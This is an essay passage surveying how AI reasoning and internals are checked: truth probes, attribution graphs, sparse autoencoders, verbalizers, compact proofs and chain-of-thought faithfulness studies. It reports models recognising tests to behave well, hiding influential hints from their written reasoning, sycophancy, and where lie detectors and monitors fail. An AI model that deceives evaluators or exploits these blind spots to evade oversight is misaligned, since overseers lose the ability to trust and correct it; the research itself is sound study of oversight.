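Probes in a model with 8 billion weights reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple original statements, but their performance fell as the text became less familiar. Haller and colleagues measured this decline as a standardised slope, where zero means no decline, and found −0.43 and −0.46 for their two kinds of probe. When they asked the same model directly whether each statement was true, the slope was −0.64, so performance declined somewhat less for the probes than for the model's answers. Slopes varied widely between models, from −0.07 for one with 4 billion weights to −1.53 for the largest they tested, which had 70 billion. Restricting the test to exam questions that the model had answered correctly did not reduce the decline.

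These probes had the right labels for the altered text and still did worse, so choosing better training data is unlikely to help probes of the same kind. However, software made the alterations, and Haller and colleagues admit that some, such as punctuation noise, are unlike anything users normally write. A bad machine translation might also change whether a statement is true.

Negation barely affected the newly trained probes, which suggests that the failure Herrmann and Levinstein found was in the older probes, not the models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) adds that results depend heavily on which layer the activations come from. A probe trained on simple facts was almost perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those facts, it had an AUC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10 but worked well in the middle layers. Testing only on plain statements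 would not have revealed this difference between layers.

Researchers can also build negation into the method. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how models respond to descriptions of AI users, used a truth-probing technique that separates the effect of truth from the effect of a "not". The probes were trained on statements about cities and translations and on their negations. In 15 models, their AUC on 200 other statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. But using a probe to accept or reject statements requires a cut-off, and when it was set to let through 1 per cent of the false statements, the median probe passed only half of the true ones.

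### Checking a step by how the model computed it

Truth probes read one state of the model at a time. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) instead tried to judge each step of a written argument from the computation that produced it. They applied their method, *Circuit-based Reasoning Verification*, to a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

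In the first stage, the researchers make the model easier to interpret by replacing a block of hard-to-interpret units in each layer with a *transcoder*. A transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder described earlier, but it uses features to imitate what the block does to its input, rather than to rebuild activations.

When the altered model writes a step such as "15 + 7 = 22", software traces back from the output to find what contributed most to it. The result is an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, and its arrows show how strongly each node influenced another. The researchers keep only the parts of the graph that account for, say, 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then reduce these to a fixed list of measurements, including the number of active features, how active they are, how densely the arrows connect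 them, and the model's confidence in its next token. They train a conventional classifier on these lists to predict whether a step is correct.

The researchers trained the classifier on steps already labelled correct or incorrect. A small program worked out and labelled each step for two artificial tasks, arithmetic and Boolean logic (expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not"). For GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, a larger language model labelled the steps and people reviewed a substantial part of its labels.

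The table gives the AUC for telling incorrect steps from correct ones. The second column shows the best rival method on each task, which in every case used the model's output probabilities. The other columns show the new method's results, arranged by the task it was trained on.

| Tested on | Best rival | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
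| Boolean | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

When trained on data from the same task, the method outperformed all the alternatives. Ordinary probes on the activations scored between 0.53 and 0.56, so the graph evidently contains information that a simple probe does not detect. But a classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than an alternative that needed no training on graphs, and two of the other transfers between tasks scored below chance. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and GSM8K, but its training data included labelled examples of every task it was tested on.

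The method also raises far too many false alarms to be a usable error detector. On the Boolean task, only 0.2 per cent of steps were wrong. In 10,000 steps there would be 20 errors, and a user who wanted to catch 19 of them would have to accept about 7,900 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a way to study why reasoning fails rather than as a practical verifier, partly because it takes too much computing power.

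Their best evidence for that purpose comes from correcting an arithmetic error. Asked to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early, getting 98. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 to get 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two corrections show that features in such a graph can cause an error, but not how often they do.

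### Where a readout gets its authority

Zhao and colleagues could train their classifier only because something else had already marked the steps. Supporters of external checks can turn this observation into a general argument, which may be called the *dependence argument*:

1. People are entitled to trust a readout only as far as somebody has validated it by comparing its verdicts with the right answers.
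2. Validation needs cases whose answers people know independently of the readout and of the model's own judgement.
3. People know those answers from measurements, calculations, documents and other external checks.
4. So readouts borrow whatever trust they deserve from external checks.

A follower of Goldman's simple formula could reject the first premise and accept an untested readout that happened to be reliable, but BonJour's clairvoyant example counts against that view here too. The premise is hard to deny for someone who has to choose between two probes, because that person needs evidence about them.

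Contrast-consistent search is the most serious challenge to the second premise. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people can test a probe's coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe that gives both possibilities a probability of 0.9 is defective. Such tests can expose a bad probe but can't confirm a good one, because the letter-counting probe is also perfectly coherent. Burns and colleagues trained without labels, but the 71.2 per cent accuracy that made their method credible came from comparing its outputs with the known answers in ten datasets.

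Judging whether an intervention corrected the model also requires knowing the right answer. The researchers could observe without knowing any arithmetic that suppressing the multiplication feature changed the model's next step, but they had to know that the answer was 147 to call the change a correction.

The third premise depends on reading "external check" broadly. An atlas can confirm the location of Paris, but the labels for the school mathematics problems came largely from another language model. That model can make mistakes, and a classifier trained on its labels may learn some of those mistakes.

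Even if the dependence argument succeeds, it explains where trust in a readout comes from but leaves open how far that trust extends. A thermometer maker marks 0 and 100 degrees using melting ice and boiling water, and people then rely on the thermometer for temperatures that nobody has measured any other way. The main objection to drawing a stronger conclusion from the argument is that a readout validated on claims people can check may likewise work on claims they can't, and would then provide something that external checks alone do not. Herrmann and Levinstein hope for this when they ask for uniformity. If a model represented truth the same way everywhere, a probe trained on settled questions could show what the model believes about open ones.

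The transfer from comparing numbers to translating Spanish supports the objection, because the two subjects have little in common except truth and falsity. Other results also support it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained truth probes on plain statements and applied them to statements in chat format, where the AUC was 0.92 in one model and 0.99 in another. The paper cautions, however, that its probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than what the model believes.

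*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) has evidence for both sides. In a 70-billion-weight model, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but failed on *sycophantic* falsehoods, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on examples of every kind, including the sycophantic ones, worked on all of them. So a common direction exists, as the objection requires, but the researchers needed labelled examples of each kind to find it. Probes also transferred to sycophancy better in models trained only to predict text than in their chat versions. If further training can change the direction a probe detects, a probe validated on one version of a model may need validating again on the next.

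The failures on "smaller than" statements and the poor transfer between reasoning tasks also count against the objection. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) provides further evidence against it, reporting that activation-based lie detectors did much worse on models trained to hide beliefs than on models that were only instructed to lie.

Nobody has a theory of truth directions that predicts where a probe will fail, as physicists can for a mercury thermometer. The thermometer reads correctly at 20 °C because mercury expands almost evenly between the two points used to calibrate it, and it stops working at about −39 °C because mercury freezes. Without a comparable theory, users learn where a probe fails by testing it on labelled examples. They can't run that test on an unchecked claim, because it has no label.

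Testing on more subjects helps, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that every labelled statement, whatever its subject, is one that people have managed to settle. In this data, "true" therefore coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "accepted by scientists". A probe that had learned one of these other properties would pass the same tests but go wrong on the unsettled claims people wanted it for.

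A fairer test would use questions that are still open. Researchers could record a probe's true-or-false predictions for several hundred mathematical conjectures now and compare them with the proofs and counterexamples that appear over the following years. But this would test the probe only on the conjectures that get settled, which may well be the easier ones.

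## How far interpretability can vouch for behaviour

By suppressing the multiplication feature, Zhao and colleagues found a part of the computation that caused the error. They could therefore explain the error as well as classify the step as wrong. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour in this way, by working out which internal parts produce it and how. With a good enough explanation, researchers could predict what a model would do in situations nobody has tested, including those where a probe has no labels to learn from.

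An explanation would have to meet four requirements to support a guarantee of that kind:

- *Complete*: it leaves out nothing that affects the behaviour.
- *Unique*: the evidence rules out incompatible explanations.
- *Causally right*: the parts it names really produce the behaviour, in the way it describes.
- *Stable*: it still holds for inputs that played no role in finding it.

Suppose researchers conclude that a model answers questions about Java functions by checking the range of the number type. If they missed another pathway that determines the answer when the user obviously hopes for a yes, their explanation is incomplete, and any guarantee based on it fails in those conversations. If the evidence fits equally well with the model having memorised famous cases such as `abs`, they can't predict how it will handle an obscure function. The range-checking feature might also be active but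 unused by later layers, or work only when the question is in English.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from the features it has learned. Researchers can therefore measure one kind of incompleteness directly, by checking how much of the variation in the original activations the rebuilt copy reproduces. However, a good copy doesn't guarantee the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from a known list of features. Three of the designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

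There is no list of true features for a real model, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind judged autoencoders by whether they helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of a model with 9 billion weights. The 4,046 training examples included *jailbreaks*, which are texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous question. The researchers kept back another 3,850 examples from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the classifiers had never seen.

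An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A classifier that could use only one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, a classifier did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's copy of the activations. On the new examples, these did significantly worse than probes trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues say the feature classifiers may have been weak because the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the ordinary probe combines many concepts. But this would not explain why probes did worse on the copy, which should have preserved whatever the ordinary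 probe used.

The autoencoders did help the team find accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results from simpler methods even for this task. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong simple method to compare them with. Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority, though they still use them.

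An ordinary probe is no more complete as an explanation. It detects one property well but leaves the rest of the computation unexplained, so its success is a reason to use probes as alarms, but not to think that anyone understands the model.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A *circuit* is a part of a network that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied a network small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and it computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

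One study ran every possible sub-network of a tiny neural network on its own. Eighty-five of these sub-networks, or circuits, reproduced XOR perfectly. Interpreting the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

They also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. XOR can be computed, for example, as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that could hold their intermediate values. To test a match, they changed a value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions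 did not show which algorithm the network was using.

When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations in the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic functions at once, up to four, presumably because it had less spare capacity. Large language models learn far more than four functions, so they might be less ambiguous than these small networks. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that language models are very different, but think that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger models should explain why.

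Researchers who only want to predict or steer a model may not mind ambiguity between explanations, because they can use whichever one works. Similarly, physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

This attitude is reasonable as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise that the researchers added, so explanations that are correct on all four must give the same answers. Nobody can test more than a tiny sample of a language model's possible inputs. Two explanations that match on the sample may make different predictions elsewhere, perhaps about how the model behaves when it is unsupervised. A guarantee would therefore need evidence that rules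 out all but one explanation, or at least a reason to think that all the explanations that fit the evidence predict the same behaviour.

### The dead salmon and the need for controls

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis. Activity in parts of the salmon's brain seemed to track the people's emotions, because the analysis had tested many places without adjusting for the number of tests. If researchers test 1,000 places where nothing is happening and accept a 5 per cent chance of error in each, they should expect about 50 false discoveries.

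*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In one demonstration, researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained version of the language model BERT. A simple probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive, presumably because even random layers pass on some information about the words.

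As a remedy, the paper proposes running the same analysis on control networks, for example with random weights or shuffled labels. If a trained network gives a stronger result than all of 20 random controls, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold. The paper calls this a low bar. Passing it is evidence that training made a difference, but several incompatible explanations may all pass.

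*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) applied more specific controls to latent reasoning models. These models feed a list of internal numbers, called a latent thought, back into themselves several times before answering, instead of writing out a chain of thought. Earlier researchers had reported that one such model, Coconut, seemed to explore several paths through a logic puzzle at once, narrowing them down as it went. Another, CODI, seemed to use its latent thoughts as a scratchpad for intermediate results in arithmetic.

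Aswal and colleagues reproduced both patterns but also found them in control models. One control was trained on the same sequence of exercises as Coconut, but it had fixed placeholders instead of latent thoughts and fed nothing back. It showed the same apparent search. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but was trained on the exercises in a less regular order showed the opposite pattern. The feedback that was supposed to explain the apparent search is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for it. On arithmetic, the placeholder model matched the correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI did.

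The researchers then removed the latent thoughts, or the placeholders in the control, and measured accuracy. The puzzles required the models to follow links through a graph, and the arithmetic came from school word problems.

| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, less regular training | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
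| Placeholder control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Removing Coconut's latent thoughts barely affected its performance on the puzzles, where they had looked most like reasoning, but greatly worsened its arithmetic. The less regularly trained version did arithmetic better without them, although another test suggested that they did influence its answers. Copying the latent thoughts from one problem into the model's work on another moved its output towards the first problem's answer. Removing a component can therefore be a misleading test of its influence, particularly since networks often have redundant pathways that take over when one is missing.

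The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Beyond GPT-2, too, a readable pattern inside a model is weak evidence of how the model reached an answer until researchers have compared the pattern with suitable controls and changed it to see what happens.

### Putting activations into words

Interpretability methods are also often unstable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which small changes to the input, or a different random starting point, radically changed an explanation. The autoencoder classifiers that failed on unfamiliar jailbreaks are another example. Newer tools might do better. Some of the most appealing are *activation verbalizers*, which translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences.

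A verbalizer is a language model that receives one list of activations from the model under study and writes a description of it. Another model tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Developers train the two models together so that the rebuilt activations match the originals as closely as possible. The theory is that a description must contain the important information if the activations can be recovered from it.

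In July 2026, researchers tested publicly available verbalizers for three models, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, on about 900 competition mathematics problems. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, so any working had to happen internally. The researchers examined each verbalizer's description of the model's activations just before the answer.

One test varied only the price of a can of soup in a problem, which changed how many cans a dollar would buy. For all three models, the rebuilt activations were further from the originals than the average over all versions of the problem was. The verbalizers' errors were therefore larger than the differences they would have to track to follow a calculation, though Gemma's descriptions still reflected some of those differences.

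The researchers also used an AI system to grade the descriptions. Gemma answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. In these cases, the descriptions mentioned the correct answer 84 per cent of the time, but singled it out from other candidates only 42 per cent of the time and resembled a line of reasoning 16 per cent of the time. For the 78 wrong answers, no description singled out the answer Gemma was about to give, and only one resembled a line of reasoning. The verbalizer was therefore least informative about errors, which users would most want to understand.

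Even a convincing description might be invented. When another language model wrote descriptions from the text of the problem alone, the best of ten attempts could be used to rebuild the activations as accurately as the real description. A verbalizer might likewise guess the problem from the activations and make up a plausible solution. However, the three models may do little reasoning that a verbalizer could report when they answer immediately, and larger models with better verbalizers might give better results.

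### Nanda's case against high reliability

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and took part in its autoencoder study. He once accepted the argument that reliable safeguards have to come from interpretability, because a deceptive model can produce any output but can't easily fake its internal processes. In May 2025 he concluded that this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

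Nanda argues that every current method of separating a network's concepts loses something, as sparse autoencoders do. It is also very hard to show that a model is not deceptive, because researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model before they could rule it out.

Some readers answered that developers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and discard the rest. This would be a good solution if anyone could do it, but others in the same discussion estimated that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts they address. A part that seems understood might also carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its features.

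Nanda doesn't think behavioural methods are highly reliable, because models can recognise tests and behave well in them. He does think these methods can work much better than simply asking a model about its intentions, for example if researchers set traps, or question many copies that cannot coordinate and look for inconsistencies. His tentative standard for high reliability is about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expects neither interpretability nor behavioural methods to reach it for systems far more intelligent than people, barring breakthroughs by future AI researchers, which he says he can't predict.

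Interpretability can be useful without meeting that standard. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal readout each miss 10 per cent of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of dangerous models get past both. If both miss the same models, the readout adds nothing. Nanda hopes internal evidence will fail in different cases from behavioural evidence, which is possible even if it fails just as often.

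By the end of 2025 Nanda's team had changed direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) illustrates the change with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared perfectly aligned, but it had recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers recorded how its activations differed between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, so they could go back to evaluating its behaviour. They did not need a detailed explanation of the model, and this intervention made the behavioural test more informative but did not replace it.

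Nanda now wants researchers to choose a task they can measure on existing models and that resembles something they will eventually need, then compare their method with simple alternatives. By this standard, he still recommends sparse autoencoders for suggesting hypotheses nobody would have thought of, but not for detecting or changing a concept researchers have already chosen.

### The case for looking inside

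Amodei is much more optimistic. He hopes for a kind of brain scan that would very likely find many types of problems in a new model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would use it to diagnose a problem, guide treatment and check the result, as doctors use an MRI. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

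Amodei's confidence came partly from circuits that researchers had traced in working models. When one model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which together with "capital" led to Austin. Teams had also used interpretability tools with some success to find problems that colleagues had deliberately planted in a model. Researchers had found only a few of the millions of circuits Amodei expected to exist, but he thought automation would speed up the work.

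Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A scan that found most problems would be very useful, even if it fell well short of 99.9 per cent. Amodei also says that progress in interpretability is not all-or-nothing. The scan's usefulness would depend mainly on which problems it missed. If it missed a random tenth, repeated scans and other tests might catch many of them, but if it missed the best-hidden deception, it would fail where Amodei most wants to use it.

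Leo Gao defends a more ambitious programme of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. A circuit is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour without the rest of the network. Gao regards this as a long-term bet and expects deep understanding to carry over when models change, whereas truth probes may need validating again after each round of training. The programme addresses a weakness in the pragmatic approach, since success on a proxy task is also only evidence about cases people can test. But the XOR results are a reason not to rely on sufficiency alone, because 85 circuits were each sufficient. A network with redundant circuits can also have no single necessary one.

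Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, share Seth and Sankarapu's doubts about behavioural evidence. They argue that interpretability is necessary to fully establish a model's alignment, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve. This is consistent with Nanda's doubts about whether interpretability will ever be sufficient. People could also accept the argument and rely on something other than alignment, such as limits on what a model can do, whatever its aims.

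Orgad and colleagues' main proposal is close to Nanda's. They want the field to judge its work by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. They complain that many studies examine single next-token predictions in small models, and they cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

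Anthropic's work on silent reasoning, published in July 2026, gives optimists about interpretability some newer evidence. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) starts from the observation that people can describe and deliberately use only some of what their brains do. For instance, they can report an image that comes to mind, but not how their brain adjusts their posture. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues argue that language models have developed a similar division.

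The blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the *Jacobian lens*, a tool for detecting concepts that a model is ready to express, whether or not it goes on to mention them. The tool measures how each activation affects later outputs, averaged over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of how quickly each output changes when each input changes slightly.) The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Once the concept "France" is active there, for example, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent.

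The researchers also intervened on the J-space and found that its patterns influence performance on tasks that need intermediate steps, even though these patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations. When they prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost abilities they describe as higher-order. These interventions give better evidence of a causal role than the readable patterns in Coconut and CODI did.

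In the same experiments, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts without the J-space, so the lens might miss problems in those processes. If a model's claim that `abs` is never negative comes from a simple association learned from tutorials, the lens might show nothing unusual. Averaging over many contexts might also hide an effect that occurs only in rare ones, such as conversations containing a secret trigger.

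### From an explanation to a proof

All the evidence so far concerns samples of behaviour. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tested whether a mechanistic explanation could support a mathematical proof instead. They trained small transformers to return the largest of several numbers and tried to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all possible inputs.

The simplest way to prove how a model behaves is to run it on every possible input. A computer can do this for four numbers that can each take 64 values, which give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, but not for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which give about 10⁴⁷⁰. An explanation of how the model works makes a shorter proof possible. If the model works by giving most weight to the largest number and copying it to the output, researchers can calculate from the model's parameters how far the smaller numbers could interfere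 in the worst case. When the interference is too small to change the answer, one calculation covers a whole group of inputs. Gross and colleagues called these shorter proofs *compact proofs*.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" devised 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations more faithful to the network gave tighter bounds. Explanations can therefore be graded without relying on whether they sound plausible. A wrong or incomplete explanation makes the proof longer or the guaranteed accuracy lower, but it can't make the proof invalid, because the calculation has to account for the actual weights.

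The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is the part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. This part looks like noise, and its effects may mostly cancel out in ordinary use. But a proof has to allow for the worst case at every layer, and these allowances compound. If each layer could increase the worst-case error by 10 per cent, 50 layers could increase it to about 117 times its original size. The guaranteed accuracy could become too low to be useful long before the error grew that much.

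Some researchers now suggest proving narrower things about larger models, such as that one component can't activate a forbidden feature for any input in a precisely defined set. Automatic solvers can handle some simple components, but attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens, is a major obstacle. The statement to be proved also has to be exact, and nobody has defined deception as exactly as mathematicians can define the largest of four numbers.

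## Whether the written reasoning is valid, and whether it produced the answer

Few users will ever have a proof about a model's weights, but most can read the reasoning it writes before its answer. Two properties of that reasoning are easy to confuse. It is *valid* if each step follows from the earlier ones, regardless of what caused the answer, and *faithful* if it describes the computation that produced the answer.

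Suppose a user asks a model whether 91 is prime and adds that a teacher says it isn't. The written reasoning in the reply could be valid or invalid, and in either case it may or may not have produced the answer, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The model finds the answer by multiplying and writes "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime". | The model copies the teacher's answer and writes "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime". |
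| Invalid | The model tries only three divisors and writes "91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime". | The model copies the teacher's answer and writes "91 is odd, so it is not prime". |

The two valid replies are identical, so reading them can't show a user whether the model would also agree with a teacher who was wrong. A user who only wants to know whether 91 is prime doesn't need to tell the replies apart, because they can multiply 7 by 13 themselves. The faithful but invalid reply is still useful for diagnosis, since it shows which divisors the model failed to try.

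### Hints that the text leaves out

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a note that an expert chose it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which models relied on inserted hints without acknowledging them. Wang's (2026) review of the evidence in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* suggests that *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, mention influential hints more often than other models do, though still far from always.

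How often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer doesn't measure how faithful its reasoning is in general. Suppose a hint changes 50 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 20 of those cases. In most of the other 30, the reasoning left out something that affected the answer. (A few answers might have changed anyway, because models often answer the same question differently on different runs.) Reasoning about a long calculation may be more faithful, because the model may need to write down intermediate results, whereas it can follow a hint without working anything out. Even in the 20 cases where the reasoning mentions the hint, it may leave out other influences that researchers didn't know to look for.

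In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that developers typically reward only the final answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward whatever text comes before it.

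### Steps that barely affect the answer

Hint experiments test a chain of thought as a whole. Zhao, Sun and colleagues instead estimated how much each step contributes to the answer, using ordinary mathematics problems. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, so that "7 × 13 = 91" might become "7 × 13 = 94". Then they cut the reasoning off after that step, added the words "The final result is", and measured the probability the model assigned to the answer it had reached with its full reasoning.

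They compared the original and altered versions of each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with altered numbers in all the earlier steps too. The first comparison shows whether the answer needs the step when everything before it is in place. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer without reliable support from the others. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

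score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 in the first comparison and from 0.40 to 0.30 in the second, the score is (0.02 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.06. The main figures count steps that scored 0.005 or less, an average change of at most half a percentage point. The researchers call these steps decorative.

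On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

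Deleting steps gave consistent results. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and prompted Nemotron3-Super-120B with what remained, it kept most of its accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly made it worse. They also trained a smaller model on shortened chains. Its reasoning on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens on average, with no loss of accuracy. (The paper describes this as a 66 per cent reduction, but these counts give 33 per cent.)

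A decorative step can still be faithful, because the score measures only whether the model uses the step's text. A model might work out 7 × 13 internally and report the result accurately, but not use the written result afterwards. A step can also strongly affect the answer without revealing how the model arrived at that step. The findings are therefore evidence against reading a chain of thought as a list of what the answer depends on, but they don't show that a third or more of it is false.

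The same team also tried to change whether a model used a step. They averaged the activations for high-scoring steps, subtracted the average for low-scoring ones, and added the difference to the activations for a chosen step. This could make the model use a self-check it would otherwise have ignored and correct an earlier mistake. Subtracting the difference could make it disregard a step. The difference computed on one dataset also worked on others.

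### Correct routes after invalid searches

The validity of reasoning written in ordinary prose is hard to judge because people can disagree about what a sentence means and whether it follows. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University avoided this problem by training models to write reasoning that a program can check exactly. Valmeekam and colleagues used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid and A*, a standard search algorithm.

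A* keeps a list of squares to explore. It repeatedly takes the square with the smallest total of steps from the start plus estimated steps remaining, adds that square's neighbours to the list, and stops when it reaches the goal. The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5), the square (1, 4) is one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal, so its total is 3. A log of the search would record this as "create 1 4 c1 c2".

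The researchers trained small transformers, with about 380 million weights, on 500,000 mazes. Each example contained a maze, the log of an A* search through it and the correct route. For each new maze, a checking program replayed the model's log and marked it invalid if it contained an illegal operation, such as entering a wall, or led to a different route from the model's answer. The researchers also trained models on the same mazes but paired each maze with the log of a search through a different one.

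The table gives percentages for models tested on new mazes of the kind they had trained on. One kind had no loops, and the other had randomly placed walls.

| Logs in training | Correct routes, loop-free | Valid logs among these | Correct routes, random walls | Valid logs among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | – | – | – |
| Correct | 79.9 | 97.7 | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| Swapped | 83.3 | 0 | 89.1 | 0 |

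When the model was trained on correct logs, nearly one in five of its correct routes through the random-wall mazes still came with an invalid log. In a separate experiment on loop-free mazes, 88 per cent of the correct routes came with a valid log when the mazes were as hard as those in training, but only 52 per cent did on the hardest mazes. One bad operation among hundreds makes a log invalid, so many of the invalid logs may have been mostly right.

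More surprisingly, models trained on swapped logs did far better than a model trained on routes alone, and at least as well as models trained on correct logs, even though a log about another maze can't describe how the model solved this one. As the researchers swapped a larger share of the logs, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share approached 100 per cent. They infer that the text helps because it is consistent, whatever it means. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of correct routes through random-wall mazes from 56 to 89 per cent for the model trained on correct logs, while its share of valid logs fell from 81 to 43 per cent. On loop-free mazes, the share of valid logs stayed at about 98 per cent.

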